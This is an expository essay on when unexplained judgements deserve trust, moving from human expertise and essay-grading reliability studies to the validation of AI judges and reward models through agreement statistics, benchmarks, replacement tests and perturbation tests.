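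On Lange's account, a user should withhold or reconsider deference if the question falls outside the domain where the system has been validated, if there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors, if a comparably reliable human or AI disagrees, or if the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider. Otherwise the user defers. Lange presents this as a way of adding the verdict to one's own reasons, but deferring in all other cases comes close to replacing those reasons with the verdict. If none of the exceptions applies, a user's mild preference for B makes no difference, although by the arithmetic above it should at least lower her confidence in A.

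The four situations are all defeaters, but they work in different ways. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the conclusion is false, such as the crash in answer A. An undercutting defeater is evidence that the verdict doesn't support the conclusion. If Ruth learns that the grader favours long answers, and A is much longer than B, she has less reason to think that A is better but no new reason to think that B is.

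With a verdict-only grader, the last of Lange's four situations is hard to recognize. Suppose Ruth notices that A cites a repealed statute. If the grader already counted this against A and still preferred it, her discovery should change her view only a little, because otherwise she would count the same fault twice. If the grader missed it, the discovery may be decisive. A score of 2.1 could result from either case. A written rationale could help if it reports what actually affected the verdict. Ruth can also test this without one by correcting the citation in A and scoring the answer again. If the score hardly changes, the grader probably gave the error no weight, and she should give her objection full weight.

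## When does unexplained human judgement deserve trust?

Ruth's evidence about her reward model ultimately rests on labelers who gave no reasons for their choices. Psychologists and examiners studied unexplained judgements like these long before machines began to grade, and found some conditions under which they are accurate.

### Two conditions for trusting intuition

Gary Klein spent much of his career studying experts such as fire commanders, who usually think of a single plan and find that it works. Daniel Kahneman studied errors of judgement. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would do. He stayed confident even after the training school's figures showed that the assessments were nearly worthless. The two men expected to disagree about intuition, but in their 2009 paper, *Conditions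 for Intuitive Expertise*, they report that they mostly agreed.

They treat skilled intuition as recognition, in which something in the situation brings to mind a stored pattern that supplies the answer. One of their examples is a group of nurses in neonatal intensive care who could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not say how they knew. As with the chicken sexers, it took outsiders to find the reasons. Researchers questioned the nurses about particular cases and drew out a list of cues, some of them missing from the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs in adults.

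If intuition is recognition, it deserves trust only under two conditions. The environment must contain cues that regularly go with the outcome, and the person must have had a chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Burning buildings and sick infants offer such cues, but share prices and long-range political events don't, so experience in forecasting them produces confidence without skill. Some environments are also misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands, which spread the disease and made the hunches come true.

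Confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold, since correct and baseless intuitions feel alike. Experts are also not equally skilled at every part of their job. For example, auditors who are expert with figures such as accounts receivable may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decisions is real but emerges only under specifiable conditions.

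A reward model gets plenty of practice and feedback. It trains on tens of thousands of pairs of responses, each marked with the one a labeler preferred. This makes it good at predicting labelers' choices, but whether those choices follow quality depends on what the labelers had a chance to learn. Someone comparing two short programs can run both and find out within minutes which one works. Someone who prefers the more confident of two answers about tax will seldom find out what happened to the taxpayer. A company might give labelers quick, clear feedback by correcting those who depart from the majority, but this would teach them to agree with the majority. If most labelers overrate confident answers, every correction will seem to confirm that confident answers are better.

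It is unclear how to apply the conditions to many holistic grades. Kahneman and Klein define a regular environment by stable relations between cues and later events, or between cues and the results of possible actions, but no later event settles whether a eulogy was good. An editor who has watched readers respond to drafts for twenty years is still better placed to judge a eulogy than someone who has only picked between pairs of texts, though readers' responses are an imperfect measure of quality.

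### Formulas against overall judgement

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared how well people, mostly clinical psychologists, and simple statistical formulas predicted outcomes such as success in education, reoffending and violence. According to Kahneman and Klein, the formulas were more accurate in almost every case, even though they used only part of the information the clinicians had.

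Dawes showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that even a crude formula can predict better than human judges. Professors at the University of Oregon had rated 111 of their graduate students on a five-point scale. The admissions committee's earlier overall ratings of these students correlated 0.19 with the professors' ratings, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Dawes put each student's test score, undergraduate grades and college selectivity on a common scale and added them with equal weights. The sum correlated 0.48 with the professors' ratings.

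The committee's figure comes from only 23 students, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.24 to 0.56. This comparison therefore proves little by itself. But equal weights also beat the judges in the other four sets of judgements that Dawes tabulated.

| What the judges estimated | Judges | Formula copying the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
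| Student grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Student grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Value of ellipses, set by a rule | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Researchers can copy a judge by finding the weights on each factor that best reproduce that person's verdicts, then using the resulting formula in the judge's place. In all five cases, the formulas outperformed the judges on average, presumably because a formula applies the judge's policy consistently and the judge does not. But formulas with random weights did about as well as the copies, provided that each factor counted in the right direction, so the judges' weights added little. The judges contributed their knowledge of which factors matter and whether more of each is better or worse. Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing and coding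 information but bad at combining it.

In a study of Hodgkin's disease that Dawes describes, expert doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients and then gave each a holistic rating of the disease's overall severity. The ratings had virtually no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a statistical combination of the coded features did predict survival. Part of the failure may be due to using the ratings for a conclusion they weren't made for, since the doctors were rating severity and not forecasting survival.

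Later reviews found a smaller and less uniform advantage for formulas. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Kahneman and Klein report that 63 of the 136 studies it reviewed favoured the formula, 65 showed no difference and 8 favoured the clinician. Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative efficiency of informal (subjective, impressionistic) and formal (mechanical, algorithmic) prediction procedures* (1996), had described formulas as almost always equal or superior. That is accurate, but nearly half of the 136 studies showed no difference.

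The gap is wider in hiring. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) found that formulas predicted job performance with an average correlation of 0.44, against 0.28 for experts' overall judgement, although many of the experts had more information. The correlations for students' grades were 0.58 for formulas and 0.48 for experts. For other academic outcomes, such as finishing a degree, they were nearly equal, at 0.47 and 0.46.

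In medicine, statistical models may have no general advantage over doctors in telling apart patients who will do well and those who will do badly. *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination* (Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 41 studies that compared doctors' forecasts with those of statistical models. The median area under the curve was 0.73 for the models and 0.71 for the doctors. Of 124 direct comparisons, 31 favoured the models, 35 favoured the doctors and 58 favoured neither. The models gave better-calibrated probabilities in the four studies that compared calibration. The reviewers judged 39 of the 41 studies to be at high risk of bias, so this is weak evidence for the doctors, but it is still a reason for caution about extending Meehl's result to every field. A doctor examining a patient may notice things that nobody entered into the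 model.

The philosophers Bishop and Trout argue from this literature that experts making high-stakes judgements would often do better to ignore most of their evidence and follow a simple formula. That advice suits parole or hiring, where someone can eventually check whether the expert or the formula was right. It is harder to apply to essay quality, because without an outcome to predict, no one can show that the formula's total is more accurate than the reader's impression.

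Dawes argued that a formula can be useful even when no outcome is measurable, as long as people agree on which factors matter and in which direction. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to change their ammunition, and officials, campaigners and ballistics experts argued over which bullet was better overall. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked the policymakers what a bullet should and shouldn't do. They then asked the ballistics experts to rate each bullet on stopping power, risk of serious injury and risk to bystanders, and gave the three equal weight. The city council accepted the resulting choice, a bullet that stopped people more effectively than the standard one and was less likely to injure them.

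The method requires that increasing a factor always moves the judgement in the same direction, whatever the other factors are. Higher test scores, for example, never make an applicant weaker. But in writing, the effect of a factor often reverses with context: more detail may improve a legal memo and ruin a letter of condolence. These reversals are the best reason to think a sensitive reader's overall impression can contain something a sum of separate factors leaves out.

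An ordinary reward model resembles a formula that copies the judges. It learns from labelers' choices and applies what it has learned the same way every time, so it could in principle be right more often than the individual labelers. But that advantage comes from removing their inconsistency, and if the labelers give length too much weight, the model will too. Unlike Dawes's formulas, which could only add up factors that a person had picked as relevant, a neural network finds its own factors, some of which may have nothing to do with quality.

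### Checklists and global ratings

Medical schools have compared overall judgement with itemized scoring more directly. In an objective structured clinical examination, candidates move through stations where they might question an actor playing a patient or stitch a wound. An examiner watches and either ticks off actions on a checklist or gives global ratings of how well the candidate performed.

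Regehr, MacRae and colleagues (1998), in *Comparing the Psychometric Properties of Checklists and Global Rating Scales for Assessing Performance on an OSCE-Format Examination*, found that experts' global ratings were more consistent than checklists from one exam station to the next and separated junior from senior surgical trainees more clearly. Filling in a checklist as well did not improve the global ratings. Ilgen, Ma and colleagues (2015) pooled later work in *A Systematic Review of Validity Evidence for Checklists Versus Global Rating Scales in Simulation-Based Assessment*, a review of 45 studies. Consistency across stations averaged 0.80 for global ratings and 0.69 for checklists. Agreement between examiners was about the same, at 0.78 for global ratings and 0.81 for checklists, so the checklists' extra detail did little to improve agreement.

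Hodges, Regehr and colleagues (1999) offer one explanation in *OSCE Checklists Do Not Capture Increasing Levels of Expertise*. Experienced family doctors earned higher global ratings than students and residents but did no better on the checklists. An experienced doctor may need only a few well-chosen questions to reach a diagnosis, and so may score no higher than a thorough beginner on a checklist that gives a point for every question asked.

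This finding fits quite well with Dawes's, though it seems to contradict it. Dawes's formulas worked because experts had chosen good factors. A checklist that counts questions uses a bad factor, and adding up bad factors consistently does not help. The studies also don't show that a single holistic grade deserves trust. Many of the global scales have several broad headings, such as handling of instruments and flow of the operation, so they fall between a single verdict and a rubric. The examiners were experts watching a skill they practise themselves. Studies also commonly use seniority to decide which method is more valid, but seniority is only a rough sign of competence.

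### When giving reasons changes the choice

Asking people to explain their judgements can make those judgements worse, as Wilson and Schooler (1991) showed in *Thinking Too Much*. They asked 49 students to taste five strawberry jams that trained tasters for *Consumer Reports* had ranked from best to nearly worst. The ratings of students who simply judged the jams had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ranking, compared with 0.11 for students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam. In a second experiment, students who analysed their reasons for choosing courses were less likely to pick the ones that earlier students had rated highly.

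Wilson and Schooler's explanation is that some reasons are easier to put into words than others. People list the reasons they can express, such as a jam being lumpy, and then adjust their preference to match. The same could happen to a labeler who has to justify each choice, because "it gives more examples" is easier to write than "it understood what she was really asking".

Analysing reasons can worsen judgement even outside matters of taste. In *Effects of Reasons Analysis on the Accuracy of Predicting Basketball Games*, Halberstadt and Levine (1999) asked self-described basketball experts to forecast tournament results, and those who analysed their reasons picked fewer winners. However, McMackin and Slovic (2000), in *When Does Explicit Justification Impair Decision Making?*, found that the effect depends on the task. Writing reasons made people worse at judging how much others would like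 an advertisement but better at estimating uncertain facts, such as the length of a river. Requiring reasons might therefore worsen a labeler's sense of tone but improve her judgement of whether a claim is plausible, and a holistic grade of a long answer involves both.

The jam study shows that improvised reasons can mislead untrained people. The students were novices, while the professional tasters, whose ranking served as the standard, had scored the jams characteristic by characteristic. The study is therefore not evidence that trained judges with a settled vocabulary do better without using it.

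### Turning impressions into marks

Examiners have had to rely on holistic grading on a large scale. *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (Diederich, French and Carlton, 1961) collected many readers' grades for the same set of student papers and found that more than half of the variation came from random error or individual readers' preferences. Recent results are not much better when graders work without a marking scheme. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of how people and machines grade legal answers, includes a study of a mock exam for German law students. Fifteen or sixteen graders marked each script using a model solution but no scheme for awarding points. On a scale from 0 to 18, the highest and lowest grades for the same script differed by 6.47 points on average.

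Testing organizations responded by training readers and checking their marks. In holistic essay scoring, readers give each essay one overall mark, but they first train on sample essays that show what each mark means. A second reader may mark the essay independently, with a third settling large differences. Supervisors can also include essays with known marks to catch readers who have become too harsh or too lenient. The known marks give readers some of the quick feedback that Kahneman and Klein ask for, though this feedback teaches them the standard the organization has chosen.

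In comparative judgement, judges see two pieces of work and say which is better, instead of giving marks. The method goes back to 1927, when the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a way to build a scale from such choices. A common version today fits the Bradley-Terry formula to the choices to give each script a value, as reward-model training does with responses. A script can be placed on the scale without being compared with every other script, because the comparisons link scripts indirectly.

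The reported consistency is very high. In a 2009 trial, 54 judges compared 1,000 pieces of writing by primary-school pupils until each piece had been compared 16 times, and the consistency coefficient was 0.96. This coefficient is the variance of the estimated values minus the average squared error of the estimates, all divided by the variance. With a variance of 4 and an average squared error of 0.16, for example, it is 3.84 / 4 = 0.96. Part of the advantage over ordinary marking is that each result drew on 16 judgements instead of one or two.

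Part of it may also be an artefact of adaptive pairing, which trials like this one use. After each round, the software pairs scripts with similar estimated values, because close contests are more informative. Suppose that all the scripts are equally good. Some will win their first few comparisons by luck, and the software will then pair them mainly with other lucky scripts. They win about half of those contests, as the model predicts for equally strong scripts, so their values stay high, and few comparisons with unlucky scripts take place to lower them. The values end up widely spread, and the formula treats that spread as real differences in quality. In simulations, Tom Bramley of Cambridge Assessment obtained substantial coefficients even when the judges chose at random.

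Bramley and Vitello (2019), in *The Effect of Adaptivity on the Reliability Coefficient in Adaptive Comparative Judgement*, also question whether adaptive pairing improves consistency. Their objection is to adaptive pairing and the reliability coefficient, not to comparative judgement itself. Researchers can avoid the problem by pairing scripts at random, or by having two separate panels judge the same scripts and correlating the resulting scales.

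Some evidence suggests that people judge better when they compare. Nagl describes an experiment, JudgmentBench, in which practising attorneys assessed answers that a model had written at three intended levels of quality. The attorneys' pairwise choices correlated with the intended order at 0.91, but their rubric scores at only 0.15. Nagl notes that nobody had checked the rubrics against graded answers, and that the better answers were better in every respect, which makes an overall choice easy. Real answers tend to be strong on one issue and weak on another.

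### What averaging repairs

*The Nature of Essay Grades in Law School* (Klein and Hart, 1968) gives perhaps the clearest picture of how reliable a panel's unexplained judgements are. Klein and Hart put the same one-hour question into the final exam in contracts at 16 law schools and collected five answers from each. The professors, 17 of them by Nagl's account, then graded all 80 answers on a five-point scale without a scoring guide. The consistency of a single professor's grades was 0.58, which means that roughly 58% of the variation in grades reflected the professors' shared view of how good the answers were. The consistency of the average of all the professors' grades was 0.96.

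The jump from 0.58 to 0.96 is almost pure arithmetic. If one grader has consistency r, the average of k graders has

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

When individual graders' scores correlate at r = 0.58, the average of two graders' scores has a reliability of 0.73. Reliability rises to 0.85 with four graders and 0.96 with 17. Individual quirks, such as one professor's harshness on poor structure or another's headache, cancel out when enough professors grade the same answer. Similarly, a reward model trained on thousands of choices by different labelers can learn what they have in common without reproducing each person's whims.

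The professors may share a mistake. Suppose that differences in legal quality account for 40% of the variation in a single professor's grades, a liking for long answers that all the professors share for 18%, and individual quirks for 42%, with no overlap between the three. One professor's consistency is then 0.40 + 0.18 = 0.58. Averaging the grades of 17 professors cuts the variation from quirks to a seventeenth, and consistency rises to 0.96. But quality still accounts for only 66% of the variation in the averaged grades, and an infinite panel would raise this only to 69%. The consistency figures would be the same if the professors had no such bias and quality accounted for the whole 58%, so they can't show whether the professors share a bias.

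These percentages are invented, but Klein and Hart's study supports the worry. An answer's average grade correlated 0.56 with its length and 0.25 with the quality of its handwriting. The correlation with length is partly justified, because a student who sees more of the legal issues needs more room to discuss them. The correlation with handwriting is harder to justify. The average grade from two laymen, who presumably could not tell good contract law from bad, correlated 0.63 with the professors' average. The laymen may have been responding to clarity, which is a real merit, but people outside the profession could see much of what the professors agreed on.

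Some evidence favours the professors too. *The Nature and Correlates of Law School Essay Grades* (Linn, Klein and Hart, 1970) analysed 79 answers from 16 schools to a common contracts question. It found that high grades went with writing about major issues instead of minor ones and with arguing both sides, which a law professor should reward. Klein and Hart also report that grades on the common question correlated 0.71 with students' grades in the course and 0.62 with their first-year averages. These correlations are weaker support than they look, because the question was part of the final exam for the course, and because the same bias would raise all of these grades together if professors in other courses also liked long answers in neat handwriting.

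More graders of the same kind can't expose an error that they all share. To expose it, someone has to change the suspected feature and leave the rest alone. This is easy for handwriting, because an examiner can type out the answers and ask for fresh grades. Length is much harder to isolate, because cutting an answer usually removes some of its content, and padding it may make it worse.

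## How is a grader validated, and what does passing show?

People who test AI graders usually collect human ratings for a set of answers, treat one rating per answer as correct (the gold label), and count how often the grader matches it. They seldom start by changing one feature of an answer and having it graded again.

### Agreement and chance

Suppose that people label 100 answers as good or bad, and an AI judge then labels the same answers.

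| | Judge: good | Judge: bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: good | 75 | 5 | 80 |
| People: bad | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The judge agrees with the people on 80 answers out of 100. A judge that called every answer good without reading it would agree just as often, because the people called 80 of them good.

Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, corrects for this. Write p for the observed agreement and c for the agreement one would expect if both sides kept their overall habits but matched only by luck. Then

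kappa = (p − c) / (1 − c).

In the example, people label 80% of answers good and the judge labels 90% good, so by chance both would label an answer good in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of cases and bad in 0.2 × 0.1 = 2%. Chance agreement, c, is therefore 0.74, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.23. For the judge that labels every answer good, c is 0.80 and kappa is 0.

The table also shows that a favourable verdict from this judge is only weak evidence that an answer is good. Overall, 80% of the answers are good, and among the 90 that the judge rated good, the share rises only to 83% (75 answers).

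Kappa has its own weakness, because it depends on the mix of good and bad answers in the test. A judge that labels 90% of good answers and 90% of bad answers correctly gets a kappa of 0.80 if half the answers are good, but only 0.43 if 95% of them are. So no single value of kappa can serve as a pass mark. Reporting the two error rates separately is more informative. The judge in the table rejects 6% of good answers and accepts 75% of bad ones.

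Some evaluators try to avoid collecting gold labels by borrowing consistency statistics from educational testing. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, tested one that measures whether answers that satisfy one checklist item also tend to satisfy the others. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 180 short science answers against ten-item checklists. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the right verdicts were known. The statistic was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for error-free verdicts, so a value of 0.52 was not evidence that the judge was inaccurate. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, the statistic ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers differed in quality. The error rates were far more useful because they showed that the judge was lenient and almost never harsh. It accepted 10.4% of the checklist items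 that were missing from an answer and rejected 0.1% of those that were present.

### Benchmark scores

Benchmarks apply the agreement test to a standard set of answers. RewardBench, for example, has about 3,000 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response. A reward model gets a pair right if it gives the chosen response the higher score, and an AI judge can do so by picking that response when comparing the two. Guessing gets half the pairs right on average. JudgeBench labels its responses by objective correctness, in subjects such as mathematics and coding, while MT-Bench uses people's votes on which chatbot's answer is better.

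Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 AI judges on all three in March and April 2026.

| Benchmark | Raw agreement, lowest to highest | Kappa, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 79% to 85% | 0.38 to 0.51 |
| JudgeBench | 65% to 96% | 0.27 to 0.88 |
| RewardBench | 83% to 96% | 0.62 to 0.90 |

The best judges score close to the maximum on RewardBench. Results on MT-Bench look much worse when measured by kappa instead of raw agreement. Much of the drop probably comes from ties, because the raw figure leaves out the pairs that people called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them. Norman and colleagues attribute the drop to chance agreement, but chance can't account for all of it. If the two answers in a pair win equally often, chance produces 50% agreement, and raw agreement of 85% gives a kappa of 0.70, well above anything in the table.

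A judge's rank on one benchmark is a poor predictor of its rank on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench, which tests how well a judge predicts the answer people would vote for, but 20th on JudgeBench, which tests how well it picks the correct answer. Whether it is a good judge therefore depends on which of these abilities someone needs.

Norman and colleagues also found highly consistent judges with a systematic bias, which repeating the same test can't expose. They showed each pair of answers in both orders, so a fair judge would choose the first position half the time. Qwen 3 8B favoured one position in 69% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in about 63%, yet both scored at least 0.95 for giving the same verdict when the test was repeated.

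Agreement between different judges has a similar limitation, because judges can all use a scale that doesn't work in the same way. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) had nine language models rate social media comments for hatefulness on ten questions, most of them with five possible responses from strong disagreement to strong agreement. On a scale that works, "strongly agree" should require a more hateful comment than "agree" does. For the questions about violence, genocide and dehumanization, the models' responses did not follow this order. Their agreement on the violence question was still 0.76, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa for several raters.

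### Can a judge replace a human rater?

An agreement figure also has to be compared with how often people agree with one another. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another only 73% of the time, so a judge that agrees with them 70% of the time may be about as good as another person. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) developed a formal test based on this comparison in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*.

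The test needs at least three people who have labelled the same 50 to 100 items. To compare the judge with one of them, say Anna, a researcher checks for each item whether the judge's label or Anna's fits better with everyone else's labels. If, over 100 items, the two do equally well on 70, the judge does better on 13, and Anna does better on 17, then the judge is at least as good as Anna on 83 items, and Anna is at least as good as the judge on 87.

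The judge trails Anna by four points, but human labels cost more, so the test includes an allowance of 15 points when the annotators are skilled. The judge counts as beating Anna if a significance test shows that its true shortfall is smaller than 15 points. In this example it does, before a correction for testing several annotators at once. The researcher repeats the comparison for every annotator, and the judge passes if it beats at least half of them. A pass therefore means that the judge is not much worse than one more annotator of the same kind, given how much cheaper it is, and it may still be slightly worse than every annotator it would replace.

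In many projects no two items have the same annotators, so this test can't be used. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares panels instead of individual annotators. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's label, and measures how much agreement the panel loses. By default, disagreement may grow by at most a tenth. If human agreement is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40 and may rise to at most 0.44, so the evidence has to show that agreement with the judge on the panel stays above 0.56.

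When prompts asked for reasoning before the label, judges passed in 71 of 201 judge-dataset pairings. The number rose to 95 when each judge could use its best prompt, though trying up to five prompts also gives a judge more chances to pass by luck. Results varied widely by dataset, from one on which every judge passed to four on which none did.

The test does pick out accurate judges when their accuracy can be checked. On one dataset of photographs whose contents are known, nine combinations of model and prompt labelled the photographs at least as accurately as the average person, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

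The result is harder to interpret for holistic grades. In simulations, a judge that answered at random could pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, because replacing a human with it could hardly lower agreement further. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, and most of their datasets in which people chose between generated outputs fell below that. It is also unclear what a gold label means when experts disagree. Replacement tests also use the human pool as the standard. If everyone in the pool prefers confident answers, a judge with the same preference will agree with them well, while a judge that isn't misled by confidence may fail.

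### Passing on one kind of answer and failing on another

The legal benchmark *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) shows how narrow a pass can be. It collected answers to 15 exam-style cases in German law. For each case, it selected one answer by a person working without AI, one by a person working with it, and one by a language model alone. Five reviewers, who didn't know where the answers came from, shared the grading so that each answer had three grades. The person who wrote the case also graded the answers.

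The main judge was GPT-5.4-mini, which scored ten criteria and so was not a holistic grader. Nagl and colleagues used the case author's grade as the standard and tested whether the judge came as close to it as each reviewer did, with an allowance of 20 points. The judge passed on the human-written answers, where it matched or beat three of the five reviewers, but failed on the AI-written answers, where it matched none of them.

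These results are uncertain. With 15 AI-written answers and three reviews of each, a reviewer had graded only nine of them on average, far below the recommended 50 to 100. Even a good judge would find it hard to pass with such a small sample. The pass is just as uncertain, because the interval around the judge's win rate of 0.60 ran from 0.15 to 0.95. But other evidence supports the results. The judge's scores correlated 0.76 with the reviewers' on human-written answers and 0.64 on AI-written ones, and the win rate fell for all six judges that Nagl and colleagues tried. One possible explanation, which they did not test, is that fluent prose hides a missing step in the argument, and language models nearly always write fluent prose.

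Most of what AI judges grade is written by AI. If a company validates its judge on old, human-written exam scripts and then uses it to compare chatbots, the validation doesn't show how well the judge grades chatbot answers.

The same study shows how a good average can hide individual errors. The judge's mean score was within 0.01 points of the reviewers' mean on a 100-point scale, but its score for a typical answer differed from theirs by about 11 points. The mean would be good evidence about the whole batch but much weaker evidence about whether a particular student should pass.

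### Does the verdict change when quality changes?

None of these tests alters an answer to see what the grader responds to, as Ruth could by correcting the repealed statute in answer A. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, made the idea systematic. They argue that a valid judge's verdict must stay the same when an edit leaves the relevant quality unchanged, and must change when an edit alters it.

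Write J(x) for the verdict on a text x, and J(x′) for the verdict on an edited version. The two measures are

S = the probability that J(x′) = J(x), when the edit preserves the quality;

R = the probability that J(x′) ≠ J(x), when the edit changes it.

S and R need to be read together, because a useless judge can score perfectly on either one. A judge that gives every text the same verdict has an S of 1 but an R of 0, while one that changes its verdict after any edit has an R of 1 but an S of 0. Most earlier research on bias in judges measured versions of S, for example by checking whether a verdict stays the same when the format changes.

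Chen and colleagues tested judgements of whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. One of their examples is the claim that a method "may improve performance in this basin". An edit can widen the claim to all basins, or strengthen it to "substantially and consistently improves performance". For comparison, other edits changed only the formatting, register or word order. A language model drafted the edits, a second model screened them, and three people decided whether each edited sentence claimed more than the original.

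Seven judges from other model families then rated the sentences on a scale. The researchers set a cut-off for each judge so that at least 90% of its verdicts stayed the same after harmless edits. On average, S was 0.945 and R was 0.319, so the judges missed about two in three of the changes people had confirmed. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest R, at 0.561, and Llama 4 Scout had the lowest, at 0.093. The judges detected widened claims more often than strengthened ones (0.383 against 0.262). They were worst at detecting the removal of a hedge such as "may", which they caught 21% of the time.

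There are several reasons not to generalize this striking result about one quality to graders as a whole. All seven judges were small or inexpensive models. The annotators saw the original and edited sentences side by side, which makes a missing "may" easier to spot than it is for a judge rating each sentence separately. The cut-offs that kept S high also lowered R. A holistic grader is also often right to ignore such an edit, because deleting one hedge from a thousand-word answer may barely change its overall quality. Finally, the 0.945 for S does not cover changes in length, because the three people could not agree on whether padding a sentence left its claim unchanged and the researchers dropped those edits.

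High agreement with human labels shows that a judge can tell the good answers in the test set from the bad ones, but not which difference between them it uses. Chen and colleagues go too far when they conclude that high agreement is evidence only of consistent verdicts, which a judge that gave every answer the same verdict would also have. On a test set with equal numbers of good and bad answers, that judge would get a kappa of 0.

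### When surface form gives the answer away

To find out how much that matters, Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors that could see only surface features such as length, punctuation, formatting and the number of hedging words. They tried them on five public test sets. Four of these consist of pairs, where guessing is right half the time. The predictors picked the labelled winner in 55% of pairs on RM-Bench, 62% on both RewardBench and its successor RewardBench 2, and 67% on MT-Bench. (The fifth, HelpSteer2, rates single responses and has no comparable figure.)

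RewardBench was designed to remove the advantage of favouring long responses. According to Chen and colleagues, it overcorrected, and always choosing the shorter response is right in 60% of pairs. RM-Bench probably does best because it includes each response in three different styles, which makes style a poor guide to the label.

A score should therefore be compared with what predictors can achieve from surface form alone, rather than with chance. A judge that agrees with 85% of the votes on MT-Bench is 35 points above chance but only about 18 points above the surface predictors. That is still a substantial margin, and the best scores on RewardBench, around 96%, are far above any that these predictors reached. A score of 65% on either set would be almost no evidence that a reward model judges more than surface form. A more sophisticated predictor might also achieve higher accuracy from surface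 form than these did.

It is unclear whether the 67% on MT-Bench counts against the test set. Its labels are people's votes, and people, like the law professors, may favour longer answers because those answers contain more. Chen and colleagues say that they cannot separate this from a plain liking for length. The difference matters for a grader trained on such votes. If length goes with quality only in the answers people voted on, the grader will be wrong about other answers that are longer but not better. This is one reason to ask what happens when a model is trained to raise its grade.

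### Grading questions the judge cannot answer

A judge that doesn't know the answer may rely on surface features. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested how well judges recognize correct answers to questions that they get wrong themselves. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with full solutions, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six language models answered all 200, and human experts marked the 1,200 answers. Five of the models then acted as judges, choosing between one correct and one incorrect answer.

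The judges worked under three conditions: with no reference answer, with their own answer as a reference, and with a correct answer written by a person. The table shows how closely two of the judges agreed with the experts, measured by kappa.

| Judge | Its own answer to the question | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Correct | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
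| GPT-4o | Incorrect | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Phi 4 | Correct | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi 4 | Incorrect | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |

Without a reference answer, GPT-4o judged answers well on questions it could answer itself but poorly on the rest, and Phi 4 did no better than chance on questions it got wrong. Giving GPT-4o its own wrong answer as a reference made its judgements worse. A correct reference restored most of the agreement, presumably because the judge then only has to compare two texts instead of solving the problem.

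Whether the reference is correct matters more than whether a person wrote it. Krumdick and colleagues compared different references across the judges, using questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. Agreement was 0.69 with a human reference, 0.61 with GPT-4o's verified answer, 0.46 with no reference, and 0.21 with a deliberately wrong reference. Checking a model's answer takes less work than writing one, but it is still necessary. Of the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 wrote for the MT-Bench questions, 15 were wrong or rested on faulty reasoning.

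Reward models have the same problem, and they judge without a reference answer. Krumdick and colleagues tested the five that scored highest on RewardBench at the time, and some of them identified correct answers no better than a program that counts the words an answer shares with a correct solution.

These models are from 2024, and newer ones can answer many more questions. The best judges in Norman and colleagues' study picked the correct response on JudgeBench about 96% of the time. But people now also want judges for harder work, including work at the limit of what any model can do, and this weakness would appear there. An overall accuracy figure can hide it, just as a figure of 90% hid a grader's poor record on legal memos. One practical check is to give the judge questions from the same field with known answers and see how many it answers correctly.

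Giving the grader a correct reference works only for the part of a holistic grade that depends on facts or valid reasoning, because an essay or a eulogy as a whole has no correct reference.

### When scores and comparisons conflict

A judge's scores can also conflict with its own comparisons. *TrustJudge*, by Wang and colleagues, reports such conflicts in 23% of pairs for Llama-3.1-70B. This figure limits how accurate the judge can be, even without gold labels to check against. In each conflicting pair, at most one of the two methods can be right, so their error rates must add up to at least 23%, and one of them must be wrong in at least 11.5% of pairs, counting a tie as an error when the answers really differ in quality. The finer scale that reduced inconsistency to 15% lowers these minimums to 15% and 7.5%. However, a judge whose scores and comparisons always match could still be wrong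 both times.

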